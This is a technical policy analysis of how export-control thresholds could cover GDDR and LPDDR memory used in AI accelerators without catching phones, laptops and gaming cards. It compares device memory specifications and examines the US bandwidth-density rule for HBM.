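# Technical thresholds for controlling GDDR and LPDDR memory without restricting consumer devices

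## Why a control on AI memory might reach beyond HBM

A technical threshold in an export control is a number that determines which goods need a licence. Since December 2024 the United States has used one to restrict sales to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast and expensive memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, sets this threshold in bandwidth per square millimetre of memory package. The memory in gaming cards (GDDR) and in phones and laptops (LPDDR) falls below it, but chip designers can build AI accelerators, processors specialised for the arithmetic of AI models, with either kind. A government that wanted to control such memory would need a different threshold that covered it without restricting the enormous trade in consumer electronics. No law or detailed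 treaty proposal appears to have set one.

### Dies, packages, pins and bandwidth

HBM, GDDR and LPDDR are all forms of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory that holds the data a processor is using. DDR, the ordinary memory of desktop computers and servers, is also DRAM. Manufacturers make DRAM as dies, small rectangles of silicon with billions of storage cells. They seal one or more dies in a package, the component that a board maker buys and solders onto a circuit board.

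Some of the package's metal contacts supply power or carry commands. The ones that carry the data itself are the data pins, and the number of them working side by side is the bus width, in bits. Each pin runs at a pin speed in gigabits per second (Gb/s). Since a byte is eight bits, the bandwidth of a package in gigabytes per second (GB/s) is:

package bandwidth = pin speed × number of data pins ÷ 8

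A package of GDDR7, the current graphics memory, has 32 data pins. At 32 Gb/s each, they carry 32 × 32 ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s.

A processor's total DRAM bandwidth is the sum of the bandwidths of the packages attached to it. A processor with a 512-bit bus can connect sixteen GDDR7 packages at full width, for 2,048 GB/s. This matches the 2 terabytes per second (TB/s) that *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) gives for Rubin CPX, an Nvidia accelerator design with the same bus width and pin speed. A designer can double the capacity without adding bandwidth by pairing each package with a second one on the back of the board and splitting the 32-bit connection between them.

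HBM gets its bandwidth from the large number of wires connecting it to the processor. Its makers stack DRAM dies and place the stack right next to the processor on an interposer, a slab of fine wiring. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, count more than 1,000 wires between the processor and one stack of HBM3E, a recent generation. Each HBM3E pin runs at only about a quarter of the speed of a GDDR7 pin. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still draw about 8 TB/s from eight stacks, so each stack supplies about 1 TB/s, as much as eight GDDR7 packages.

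### How memory limits AI

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight (a learned number in the model) that it reads from memory on many tokens (word fragments), so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast this phase runs. In the second, called decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time. For each token, it has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far.

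Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can decode. A chip that must read 100 GB for every token can generate at most 20 tokens a second at 2 TB/s and 80 at 8 TB/s, however fast its arithmetic. Operators ease this limit by reading the weights once to serve many users, but the chip must still read a separate KV cache for each user. In their HBM article, Patel and colleagues conclude that bandwidth limits most language-model inference, which means running a trained model.

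A chip's memory capacity limits the size of the model it can hold. The weights of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, take up 335 GB even at four bits per number, so they do not fit on a chip with 128 GB. The operator can split the model's layers across several chips and pass results from one to the next, but this adds delay. Long conversations need more memory because the KV cache grows with every token.

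During pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of text, memory holds the model's weights, the intermediate results of each layer, the corrections that the training procedure computes from those results, and running statistics about those corrections. Pre-training does a lot of arithmetic per byte, though, so bandwidth is less often the limit. Reinforcement learning has made bandwidth matter more in training, because the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their grades, and generating attempts is inference.

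No kind of DRAM is best on every count:

| Memory | Speed | Capacity | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Highest, from a very wide connection | Large for its footprint, but only so many stacks fit beside a processor | Low per bit moved, high in total | Highest per gigabyte |
| GDDR | High, from fast pins | Small per package | Higher per bit moved than HBM | Under half of HBM per gigabyte, for GDDR7 |
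| LPDDR | Moderate | Large | Low | Well below HBM |
| DDR | Lowest per processor in typical use | Large, often on plug-in modules | Moderate | Low |

HBM is expensive for physical reasons. Each die in the stack gives up area to vertical connections that carry power and signals to the dies above. SK Hynix, the leading HBM maker, fits 85% more bits into a square millimetre of one of its DDR4 dies than into its HBM3. HBM uses little energy per bit because its wires are short, yet Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026) credits GDDR7 with dramatically lower power consumption. Both can be true because the GDDR7 accelerator was to move about a tenth as much data per second as its HBM counterpart.

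### Why HBM came first

HBM is convenient to control. Three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, make 97% of it, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a policy commentary. They make it separately from the processor, and another firm later packages the two together. A government can therefore withhold HBM from a country that makes its own processors.

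China is in that position. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese factories could make enough processor dies for millions of Huawei's Ascend accelerators a year, and that HBM would be the bottleneck. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, reached a similar view in 2026, estimating that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's computing output through 2028.

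Writers on AI treaties also rely on the HBM bottleneck. The notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about AI risk, suggest monitoring HBM production and list a large HBM capacity among the features that could help inspectors recognise an AI chip. An accelerator without HBM would lack that feature, though the notes list others, such as specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that monitoring chip production is feasible partly because there are only three HBM producers, and it leaves consumer graphics processors out of scope. It reports export controls on non-AI chips in only one of the eight treaty proposals it surveys.

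The bottleneck is much weaker for other DRAM. CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, was only beginning to produce HBM in quantity at the start of 2026, but Epoch AI reports that it was already making LPDDR in meaningful volume. In their Huawei article, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to account for just under 15% of the world's DRAM production that year. An export control on LPDDR would deny China something it can partly make for itself. A treaty that monitored factories in every member state would avoid this weakness, but its inspectors would have to track memory through the same plants that supply phone makers.

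### Accelerators without HBM

A control on AI memory might need to reach beyond HBM because a state that cannot buy HBM can design accelerators around other memory that it can buy or make. Huawei seems to have done this with its Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in early 2026 with 128 GB of memory at 1.6 TB/s, half the bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C. Epoch AI infers that the memory is close to LPDDR, partly because a purported photograph shows the memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM. This is likely but not certain, since CXMT may have designed custom memory.

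Epoch AI's median estimate is that 950PRs will make up 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei produces in 2026. Multiplying out its figures for each model gives the 950PR about 43% of the total computing power and about 31% of the memory bandwidth. A control limited to HBM would not cover these chips.

Whether such chips matter is disputed. SemiAnalysis, the semiconductor research firm that published all three articles by Patel and various co-authors, is sceptical. In one sentence of its Huawei article of 8 September 2025, it dismissed China's other option, slower GDDR and LPDDR, as unsuitable for leading language models trained with modern reinforcement learning and for large-scale inference. Judging by the firm's HBM article, the reason is probably that decode needs bandwidth and reinforcement learning involves a great deal of decode.

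Two days later the firm called Nvidia's GDDR7-based Rubin CPX a game changer for inference. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because Rubin CPX would use cheap memory only for prefill, which wastes HBM. Nvidia planned to install 144 of them in a rack with 72 HBM-equipped chips that would handle decode. Based on the specifications in Patel and colleagues' CPX article, the GDDR7 chips would have provided about 55% of the rack's arithmetic but only 16% of its memory bandwidth.

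Nvidia then backed away from the design. Tom's Hardware noticed that Rubin CPX was missing from the company's roadmap slides in March 2026, and ServeTheHome reported that Nvidia representatives more or less ruled it out when asked. Schilling's *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* later reported a revival for early 2027, with HBM4 replacing the GDDR7. This supports the sceptics, but less than it might, because the March slides instead highlighted Nvidia's Groq 3 processors, which rely mainly on SRAM, a very fast memory built into the processor die. A threshold on DRAM packages, including HBM, would not cover this memory.

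Other companies have invested in designs without HBM. Intel (2026) describes an air-cooled inference card, code-named Crescent Island, with up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, the current low-power generation. *‘Put every prompt in its place’* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered its launch in October as the GPU D-series. Techzine's *Intel expands AI portfolio with Crescent Island GPU* (2025) links Intel's choice of memory to the short supply and high price of HBM. Qualcomm has an accelerator rack with 43 TB of LPDDR5X, which *Qualcomm targets Nvidia, AMD, Huawei with Dragonfly AI accelerator rack* (Amir, 2026) presents as an alternative to the HBM-based norm. Intel markets its card for inference, where capacity and running cost can matter more than peak speed, so the card is not evidence that anyone could train a leading model on LPDDR.

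SemiAnalysis's claim therefore looks too strong for inference but may well be right for the frontier. Nvidia has the largest HBM allocation in the world, so its designs show what works best when HBM is available. Under embargo, Huawei's choice in early 2026 was closer to an LPDDR-class chip or no chip. Even a slow accelerator can handle prefill, which frees scarce HBM for decode. Epoch AI, however, finds no sign in the memory specifications of Huawei's roadmap through 2029 that the company plans to repeat this approach, and does not expect alternative memory to close the production gap with Nvidia by 2030. It allows that a severe shortage could change the roadmap, or that new algorithms could make models less dependent on bandwidth.

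On this evidence, extending the control beyond HBM would slow a sanctioned state's inference more than its frontier training, and only to the extent that the state depends on foreign memory. That modest gain would justify only a small burden on other DRAM buyers.

### The two errors

A good threshold covers memory bound for AI accelerators but not memory for consumer devices. If the control covers memory for phones, laptops or gaming cards, that is a false positive, which we call consumer capture. Missed AI use is a false negative, in which the control doesn't cover memory for an HBM-free accelerator, meaning a data-centre AI chip that uses GDDR, LPDDR or DDR in place of HBM.

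Lowering a cutoff misses less of the memory used for AI but tends to restrict more consumer devices, and raising it does the reverse. A cutoff may keep both errors small if accelerator makers buy faster or larger parts than consumer firms do, but not if they buy the same part. TechSpot (2026) describes the LPDDR5X in Intel's accelerator as consumer-oriented memory. If an identical package goes into both a laptop and an accelerator, any test of the package alone will treat the two uses alike and get one of them wrong. A rule would then have to consider something else, such as the finished device or the buyer.

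A threshold could classify nearly all of the world's LPDDR correctly and still miss enough to supply Huawei's whole production run of 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips. At 128 GB each, those chips need 96 million GB of memory. Six million laptops with 16 GB each contain the same amount, and that is a small part of one year's laptop sales.

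## The memory in phones, laptops, gaming cards and AI accelerators

AI products and consumer devices largely use the same memory packages, and a threshold on packages can separate the two uses only where the packages differ. The LPDDR5X on Intel's new inference card appears to run at the same pin speed as the memory in a good 2026 laptop, and more slowly than the memory in a flagship phone. Nvidia runs the GDDR7 on its server card more slowly than on its top gaming card. AI products differ mainly in how many packages they carry. The memory for Nvidia's server processors is a partial exception, because it comes on modules designed for servers.

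In the table below, an asterisk marks a calculation or inference from other published figures. The other entries are specifications published by makers or hardware reporters. The last column gives total DRAM bandwidth per processor, or per card for Qualcomm's AI200.

| Device | Memory | Packages | Data pins per package | Pin speed (Gb/s) | GB per package | Total GB | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) |
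|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Consumer** | | | | | | | |
| Flagship phone (Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5) | LPDDR5X | 1 | 64 | 10.7 | 12–16 | 12–16 | 85* |
| Thin laptop (Intel Core Ultra Series 3) | LPDDR5X | 2 | 64 | 9.6 | 16 | 32 | 154* |
| Large-memory PC (AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395) | LPDDR5X | 8 | 32 | 8 | 16 | 128 | 256 |
| Mac Studio (Apple M3 Ultra) | LPDDR5 | 8* | 128* | 6.4* | 64* | 512 | 819 |
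| Gaming laptop (RTX 5090 Laptop) | GDDR7 | 8* | 32 | 28 | 3* | 24 | 896 |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | GDDR7 | 16 | 32 | 28 | 2 | 32 | 1,792 |
| **AI and professional** | | | | | | | |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation | GDDR7 | 32 | 32 (16 in use) | 28 | 3 | 96 | 1,792 |
| RTX PRO 6000, server | GDDR7 | 32 | 32 (16 in use) | 25* | 3 | 96 | 1,597 |
| Rubin CPX, original design | GDDR7 | 32* | 32 (16 in use)* | 32 | 4* | 128 | 2,048* |
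| Intel GPU D-series | LPDDR5X | 20 | 64* | 9.6* | 8* or 24* | 160 or 480 | 1,500 |
| Qualcomm AI200, per card | LPDDR5X | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | 768 | 7,400* |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Probably LPDDR-class | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | 128 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia Vera server CPU | LPDDR5X modules | 32* | 32* | 9.6* | 48* | 1,536 | 1,200 |

### Consumer devices

Many premium Android phones of 2026 run on Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5. All 64 of its memory data lines lead to one package, which phone makers usually mount on top of the processor to save space. *Snapdragon Summit 2026 Hits and Misses* (Baburajan, 2026) reports that Qualcomm has already unveiled a successor, so a control written in 2027 would have to account for faster phones than the one in the table.

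Intel (2026) lists memory speeds for its Core Ultra Series 3 laptop chips in megatransfers per second (MT/s), where 1,000 MT/s equals 1 Gb/s per pin. One version supports LPDDR5X at 9,600 MT/s. Another supports LPDDR5X at 8,533 MT/s and DDR5 at 7,200 MT/s. The memory bus is 128 bits wide, and laptop makers can fill it with two 64-pin packages or four 32-pin ones.

Some personal computers have far more memory than this. AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 supports 128 GB on a 256-bit bus, and buyers use such machines to run language models at home as well as for ordinary work. Apple's M3 Ultra Mac Studio, introduced in 2025, has up to 512 GB, slightly more than the largest version of Intel's data-centre card. If Apple kept the eight-package layout of its earlier Ultra chips, as assumed in the table, this desktop computer has the largest memory packages of any device listed. Apple mounts the packages beside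 the processor in a single unit, so they cross borders as part of a computer or a processor assembly.

Nvidia's RTX 5090 has been the top gaming card for an unusually long time. TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumors* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia had no plans for a new gaming card in 2026 and had delayed the next series, both because of the DRAM shortage. The RTX 5090's sixteen memory packages give it more bandwidth than Intel's accelerator or, on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's. Any cutoff on a device's total DRAM bandwidth that caught those two accelerators would also catch the RTX 5090, unless the rule had a second condition.

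GDDR7's high pin speed comes from the way it signals. Ordinary GDDR6 switches each pin between two voltage levels, so each signal carries one bit. GDDR7 uses three levels, so two signals in a row have nine possible combinations. That is enough to encode three bits, or 1.5 bits per signal on average. *JEDEC Publishes GDDR7 Memory Spec* (Smith and Shilov, 2024) reports that the standard allows 48 Gb/s per pin, or 192 GB/s per package, and dies of up to 8 GB. The first parts reached only 32 Gb/s per pin and 2 GB per die.

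### AI products, and which of them exist

Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 is the GDDR7 product that AI buyers can most easily get. It comes in workstation and server versions, both with 96 GB. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips* (2026) puts the card's bandwidth at 1.6 to 1.79 TB/s, which is consistent with the separate figures for the two versions. Nvidia reaches 96 GB on a 512-bit bus by mounting 32 packages across both sides of the board, with each package using half of its data pins. The card therefore has three times the memory of an RTX 5090 but no more bandwidth.

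Nvidia also designed Rubin CPX to use GDDR7 in data-centre racks, but PC Gamer relays a report in the Korean publication The Elec that Nvidia had ordered neither the GDDR7 nor the circuit boards for the chip. The version now planned for early 2027 uses HBM4. 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目* summarises research by the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, who expects this version to have 168 GB of HBM4, against 288 GB on the standard Rubin chip. Rubin CPX is therefore no longer an HBM-free accelerator, and an HBM control could cover its memory.

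The cancelled design is still a useful test case because it would have needed larger memory packages than the 2 GB and 3 GB ones in Nvidia's gaming products. Nvidia announced it with 128 GB, and according to Patel and colleagues it had a 512-bit bus. Sixteen packages on a bus that wide would have had to hold 8 GB each, the maximum the standard allows for one die. With packages on both sides of the board, there would have been 32, and 4 GB each would have been enough.

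Intel's GPU D-series card, developed as Crescent Island, is better documented than most. Intel gives a bandwidth of 1.5 TB/s and a power limit of 350 watts. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) reports a 1,280-bit bus, and board photographs published by Tom's Hardware show positions for twenty memory packages, which works out to 64 data pins per package. The bandwidth works out to about 9.4 Gb/s per pin, and the nearest standard LPDDR5X speed is 9.6 Gb/s. Intel's own version has 160 GB, or 8 GB per package, while its partners can build versions with up to 480 GB, or 24 GB per package.

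Earlier estimates of this card's bandwidth were much too low. Working from the photographs, Tom's Hardware had assumed a 640-bit bus and a bandwidth well under 1 TB/s, which would have been right if each of the twenty packages had 32 data pins. Memory makers also sell LPDDR5X packages with 64 data pins, so counting the packages on a board leaves its bandwidth uncertain by a factor of two. An inspector would also need to read the part numbers.

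The card was not yet in general use in late 2026. TechSpot reported that Intel planned to send out samples in the second half of that year, with wider availability expected in 2027.

Qualcomm is slightly further along. It announced the AI200 in October 2025 (Qualcomm, 2025) and made it available to selected customers for evaluation in November 2026 through Cirrascale, a cloud provider. Qualcomm's product page, *AI200*, lists 0.414 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth for a rack of 56 cards, or about 7.4 TB/s per card. That is close to the 8 TB/s that Nvidia's Blackwell gets from HBM and almost five times the figure for Intel's card.

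If the figure is pure LPDDR5X bandwidth, the card would need about 6,200 data pins at 9.6 Gb/s each, or some 96 packages with 64 pins each. That is an unusually large number, but 96 packages of 8 GB would also give exactly 768 GB, the card's stated capacity. Qualcomm has not confirmed this configuration. It is also unclear how many processors share the memory. With four on a card, each would have about 1.85 TB/s, hardly more than an RTX 5090, so a threshold on bandwidth per processor would treat the card very differently from a threshold on bandwidth per card.

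Huawei's Ascend 950PR, already in mass production, is the most important accelerator in the table for a control aimed at China, and the least documented. Its total memory capacity and bandwidth are known, but not the memory packages that provide them.

Vera, in the last row, is a general-purpose processor that works alongside Nvidia's HBM-equipped Rubin chips, not an HBM-free accelerator. Nvidia specifies up to 1.5 TB of LPDDR5X for each Vera and puts 36 of them in a rack, for a total of up to about 54 TB, more than Qualcomm's whole AI200 rack. This memory holds data that does not fit in the scarcer HBM, and a state with its own HBM-equipped accelerators might want LPDDR5X for the same purpose.

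### The same parts on both sides

Micron appears to sell the same GDDR7 parts for consumer devices and AI. Its brochure offers one family for gaming PCs, notebooks, consoles and AI inference, without assigning either of two speeds, 28 and 32 Gb/s, to one of these markets. The slower 2 GB package has the part number MT68A512M32DF-28:A, in which 68 stands for GDDR7, 512M32 for the capacity and the 32 data pins, DF for a 12 by 14 millimetre package, and 28 for the speed. The faster version has 32 in place of 28.

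An RTX 5090 needs this kind of package, with 2 GB of memory and 32 data pins running at 28 Gb/s per pin. Micron doesn't name the cards that use its part, and Samsung also makes GDDR7, so a particular card may carry another maker's equivalent. A threshold gives the same result for any two packages with the same specifications, whoever makes them.

The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card, and the laptop version of the RTX 5090 both use 3 GB packages. The laptop version has 24 GB on a 256-bit bus, which has room for eight packages at full width, so each must hold 3 GB. A rule that covered 3 GB packages in order to reach the professional card would also cover the memory in expensive gaming laptops.

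For LPDDR5X, the match between accelerators and consumer devices is close but harder to prove. Intel's 160 GB card needs 8 GB packages with 64 data pins and a speed of 9.6 Gb/s. A 16 GB laptop with Intel's Core Ultra chip can use two such packages. The largest version of the card, with 480 GB, needs 24 GB packages, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) notes that Samsung already sells them. SK Hynix began supplying LPDDR5X packages of that capacity for a OnePlus phone in 2023.

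Packages that fit that description may still differ. One designed to sit on top of a phone's processor can have a different arrangement of contacts from one designed for a circuit board, even with the same dies inside. Only a teardown of a finished card could show whether its packages carry the same part number as a particular laptop's. A government could try to restrict packages by contact arrangement, but laptop packages would still be available, and an accelerator designer could use any arrangement the rule didn't cover.

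Pin speed doesn't separate AI accelerators from consumer devices among the LPDDR5X products, because the phone has the fastest memory in the group. Among the GDDR7 products, the server version of the RTX PRO 6000 runs its memory at about 25 Gb/s, slower than the gaming card's 28 Gb/s. These are running speeds, but a customs officer would see the rated speed printed in the part number. Nvidia can run a 28 Gb/s part below its rating in a server, where heat and reliability matter more than in a gaming PC. Only the original Rubin CPX was planned to run faster than the gaming hardware in the table, at 32 Gb/s, and Micron also sells memory of that speed for gaming.

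### Where AI memory does differ

Capacity separates consumer devices from AI hardware better when measured per device than per package. In the table, gaming cards have at most 32 GB and accelerators have at least 96 GB. The separation is less clear for LPDDR, because individuals buy PCs and Macs with 128 GB or more. Per package, the ranges overlap almost entirely. The main outlier among AI hardware is Vera. Its 1.5 TB is consistent with eight 192 GB modules of four packages each, which would mean 48 GB per package, twice the capacity of the largest phone package. Apple's Mac Studio may have even more memory per package than Vera.

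Server buyers care about error correction (ECC), in which the memory stores extra check bits so that it can detect and repair flipped bits. ECC does not distinguish server GDDR7 from consumer GDDR7, because the standard builds it into every die, including those in gaming cards. According to Smith and Shilov, each 256 bits of data come with at least 16 check bits, enough to correct any single-bit error and detect any double-bit error. Makers added ECC because larger dies are harder to produce without flaws.

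On professional graphics cards, the processor has usually added a further layer of error protection by storing its own check data in ordinary memory. Smith and Shilov expected this to continue with GDDR7. A card sold with ECC can therefore use the same memory packages as a card sold without it.

Intel's accelerator seems to work in a similar way. *Crescent Island* (Mohan and Jiang, 2026) lists ECC and parity checks among the card's features. ServeTheHome adds that the card can stop using a faulty region of memory or permanently replace it with spare cells. DDR server modules often have extra chips to hold the check bits, but twenty 64-pin packages take up all of Intel's 1,280-bit bus, leaving no package for them. The protection must therefore come from the processor or from features inside ordinary LPDDR5X packages. A rule that mentioned ECC would describe the accelerator but not the memory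 Intel buys for it.

The module is a more promising way to distinguish AI servers from consumer devices. SOCAMM is a small removable board of LPDDR5X packages that Nvidia developed for AI servers. Nvidia planned to introduce it with the Blackwell generation, but Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia postpones disruptive new SOCAMM memory tech* reports a delay to Rubin. Phones have no room for such a module and today's laptops do not use it, so a control on it would burden few consumers. Laptops have their own removable LPDDR5X module, LPCAMM2, so the control would have to specify the server module's shape or connector rather than cover any board with LPDDR5X. Companies could also easily avoid the control by soldering the memory down, as Nvidia did with Grace, Vera's predecessor, and Intel did with its card.

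Temperature grade, the range of temperatures in which the maker guarantees that a part will work, is a poor way to distinguish server memory from consumer memory. TrendForce's *Qualcomm Targets NVIDIA, AMD with LPDDR-Based AI Chips* raises the durability of phone-type memory in hot servers as a concern, but Micron's numbering for GDDR7 lists only a commercial grade, the lowest, for both gaming and AI. Makers do offer LPDDR5X in wider grades, mainly for cars and industrial equipment. A threshold on temperature grade would restrict carmakers' memory, and an accelerator maker could stay below it by using lower-grade memory with better cooling. Qualcomm already offers liquid cooling for the AI200.

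### How many devices a mistake would affect

Consumer markets are so large that a threshold set slightly wrong would cover more consumer devices than all the HBM-free accelerators known to be produced. The table compares rounded 2025 shipments with the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026. The last two columns are calculations.

| Market | Devices a year | 1% of the market | Compared with Ascend 950PR output |
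|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | About 1.25 billion | 12.5 million | 17 times as many |
| PCs | About 280 million | 2.8 million | Nearly 4 times as many |
| Graphics cards for PCs | About 40 million | 400,000 | About half as many |

The totals for 2026 are probably lower. Baburajan (2026), in *Qualcomm FY2026 Revenue Falls 2% to $43.24 Billion*, attributes Qualcomm's lower revenue to weaker sales of smartphone chips, and TweakTown relayed a report that Nvidia was cutting production of its RTX 50 series. A drop of about 10% would not change the comparison.

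The 750,000 is a minimum for AI accelerators. It leaves out the server version of the RTX PRO 6000, for which Nvidia gives no sales figures, and any AI200 or D-series cards that customers have, which are likely to be few so far. Qualcomm aims for $15 billion of data-centre revenue in its 2029 financial year, about a third of what the entire company earned in 2026, but that target can't be converted into a number of accelerators without a price per card.

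A given threshold would not affect every phone or PC. Cheaper phones still use older LPDDR4X, many PCs use DDR5, and RTX 5090s are a small share of graphics cards, though the exact figure is unpublished. A control on stand-alone memory would count packages rather than devices. Because an accelerator uses many more packages than a consumer device, this narrows the gap between the two somewhat.

If a quarter of the world's phones had LPDDR5X packages as good as those on Intel's card, and accelerator makers built a million such cards a year, the phones would need about 310 million packages and the accelerators 20 million. A threshold low enough to cover the accelerators' memory would also cover about sixteen phone packages for every accelerator package, before counting laptops.

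## How the US rule defines HBM by bandwidth density

The US control on HBM largely avoids this overlap, because few consumer devices contain HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the control on 5 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule added paragraph c to entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the US catalogue of goods that may need an export licence. Paragraphs a and b already covered AI processors.

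An exporter needs a licence to send HBM covered by 3A090.c to Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, including China. It also needs one if the buyer is elsewhere but has its headquarters in one of these places. BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for buyers headquartered there and approve them for foreign companies' factories in China. Because SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, BIS extended an existing rule on foreign goods made with US technology to cover HBM.

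### The wording of entry 3A090.c

The entry covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" greater than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. BIS defines the term in a technical note, which it reprinted with the rest of the entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The formula is:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (GB/s) ÷ area of the package or stack (mm²)

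HBM makers usually sell bare stacks, so the area is usually the stack's footprint. If the stack comes inside a package, the exporter must use the package's area and the packaged device's bandwidth.

This lets a seller lower the figure somewhat by using a bigger package. An ordinary stack of HBM2, the generation introduced in 2016, delivers 256 GB/s from about 92 mm². In a 128 mm² package, its bandwidth density would be exactly 2 GB/s per mm², and the control applies only above 2. Enlarging the package is much less practical for newer memory. An HBM3E stack with 1,178 GB/s would need a 589 mm² package, almost five times the stack's own footprint, and few packages that large could fit within reach of HBM's short wires.

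JEDEC, the industry body that standardises memory, publishes a specification for each generation of HBM, but BIS does not rely on it. Under 3A090.c, HBM includes any DRAM chip above the bandwidth density threshold, whether or not it conforms to a JEDEC standard for HBM. A maker therefore can't avoid the control by changing the number of data pins and renaming the product. A GDDR or LPDDR package that crossed the threshold would also legally be HBM. It is not entirely clear whether the definition covers other technologies, such as stacks of flash memory with an HBM-like connection, because BIS writes that HBM "includes" DRAM above the threshold without saying what else it might include.

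The entry does not cover a component that combines HBM with a processor if its "dominant function" is processing. BIS assesses these components under paragraphs a and b, which are based on the processor's TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing speed) and its TPP per square millimetre of die. The entry includes no test for deciding which function is dominant.

Every HBM stack sits on a base die that contains some logic, so a seller might have argued that any stack was a combination of memory and logic. BIS closed this gap by stating that the control includes HBM permanently attached to a logic chip that acts as its control interface and contains a PHY (the circuits that send and receive electrical signals). HBM may become harder to distinguish from a combination of memory and logic, because memory makers are developing custom base dies that take over some of the processor's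 work.

The rule also leaves unclear which speed to use when calculating memory bandwidth density. For processors, BIS tells exporters to use the theoretical maximum and to assume the highest value in the maker's published literature, but it gives no such instruction for memory. If a maker labelled an HBM3 stack as running at 1.8 Gb/s per pin, less than a third of the standard speed, the stack would have a bandwidth density of about 1.9 on paper, even if the buyer could run it at full speed. BIS would probably reject such a label, but a future rule could remove the doubt by applying the processor instruction to memory.

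### BIS's reasons for using density

BIS wanted to restrict HBM because China's own AI chips depended on imports of it. According to BIS, a faster processor needs more memory capacity and bandwidth to be used fully. Almost all advanced chips for AI data centres used HBM.

BIS also wanted to avoid restricting consumer memory. Makers optimise HBM for very high bandwidth, unlike general consumer-grade DRAM, so BIS expected a threshold on bandwidth density to "narrowly target controls at HBM". It chose density over bandwidth alone so that the control would still apply if a chip used more, smaller HBM chips, a change BIS thought would add little to the cost.

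If BIS had instead set a limit of 500 GB/s per stack, a maker could have avoided it by splitting each stack into two smaller ones. An HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s through 1,024 data pins and takes up about 121 mm². Two stacks, each with 512 pins and half the area, would each deliver about 410 GB/s, below the limit, and together would give the processor the same bandwidth in the same space. Splitting the stack doesn't avoid the actual rule, because each half still has a density of 6.8 GB/s per mm².

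The rule does not stop a designer from spreading many slower packages across a large board. Intel's D-series card reaches 1,500 GB/s, almost as much as two HBM3 stacks, with twenty LPDDR5X packages that each fall far below the rule's density threshold. Density matters for HBM because it has to sit right beside the processor, where space is scarcest. Memory that can sit further away has more room.

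Bandwidth density also leaves out capacity, although BIS gave capacity as one of its reasons for the control. A 16 GB stack and a 24 GB stack with the same speed and footprint have the same bandwidth density. This hardly matters for HBM, since every generation exceeds the threshold.

### Densities from HBM2 to HBM4

BIS said in 2024 that all HBM stacks then in production exceeded 2 GB/s per mm², but it gave no figures for individual generations. The last three columns of the table below are calculations. The final column gives the area at which each stack's bandwidth density would be exactly 2 GB/s per mm², so the control would no longer apply.

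| Memory | Data pins | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Stack area (mm²) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area for a density of 2 (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, slow | 1,024 | 1.6 | 92 | 205 | 2.2 | 102 |
| HBM2, ordinary | 1,024 | 2.0 | 92 | 256 | 2.8 | 128 |
| HBM2, fast | 1,024 | 2.4 | 92 | 307 | 3.3 | 154 |
| HBM2E | 1,024 | 3.6 | 110* | 461 | 4.2 | 230 |
| HBM3 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 121* | 819 | 6.8 | 410 |
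| HBM3E | 1,024 | 9.2 | 121 | 1,178 | 9.7 | 589 |
| HBM4 | 2,048 | 8.0 | 150* | 2,048 | 13.7 | 1,024 |

SK Hynix has listed its HBM2 stack at 7.75 by 11.87 mm, and Micron has listed its HBM3E stack at 11 by 11 mm. An asterisk marks an assumed area. The assumed area for HBM4 allows for the larger footprint that JEDEC announced while developing the standard.

The figures agree with BIS's statement, although the slowest HBM2 is only about 10% above the threshold. For HBM3 and later generations, errors in the assumed areas would not change the result. An HBM4 stack would have to cover more than 1,000 mm² to fall below the threshold, and even the largest processor dies are smaller than that.

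Bandwidth density rises about fivefold from ordinary HBM2 to HBM4. Makers first raised the pin speed and then, with HBM4, doubled the number of pins, while the footprint grew by perhaps 60%. But density is only a rough guide to how advanced a stack is. First-generation HBM, from 2015, provided 128 GB/s from a stack of about 40 mm², or 3.2 GB/s per mm², which is more than ordinary HBM2 provides.

### The second line, at 3.3

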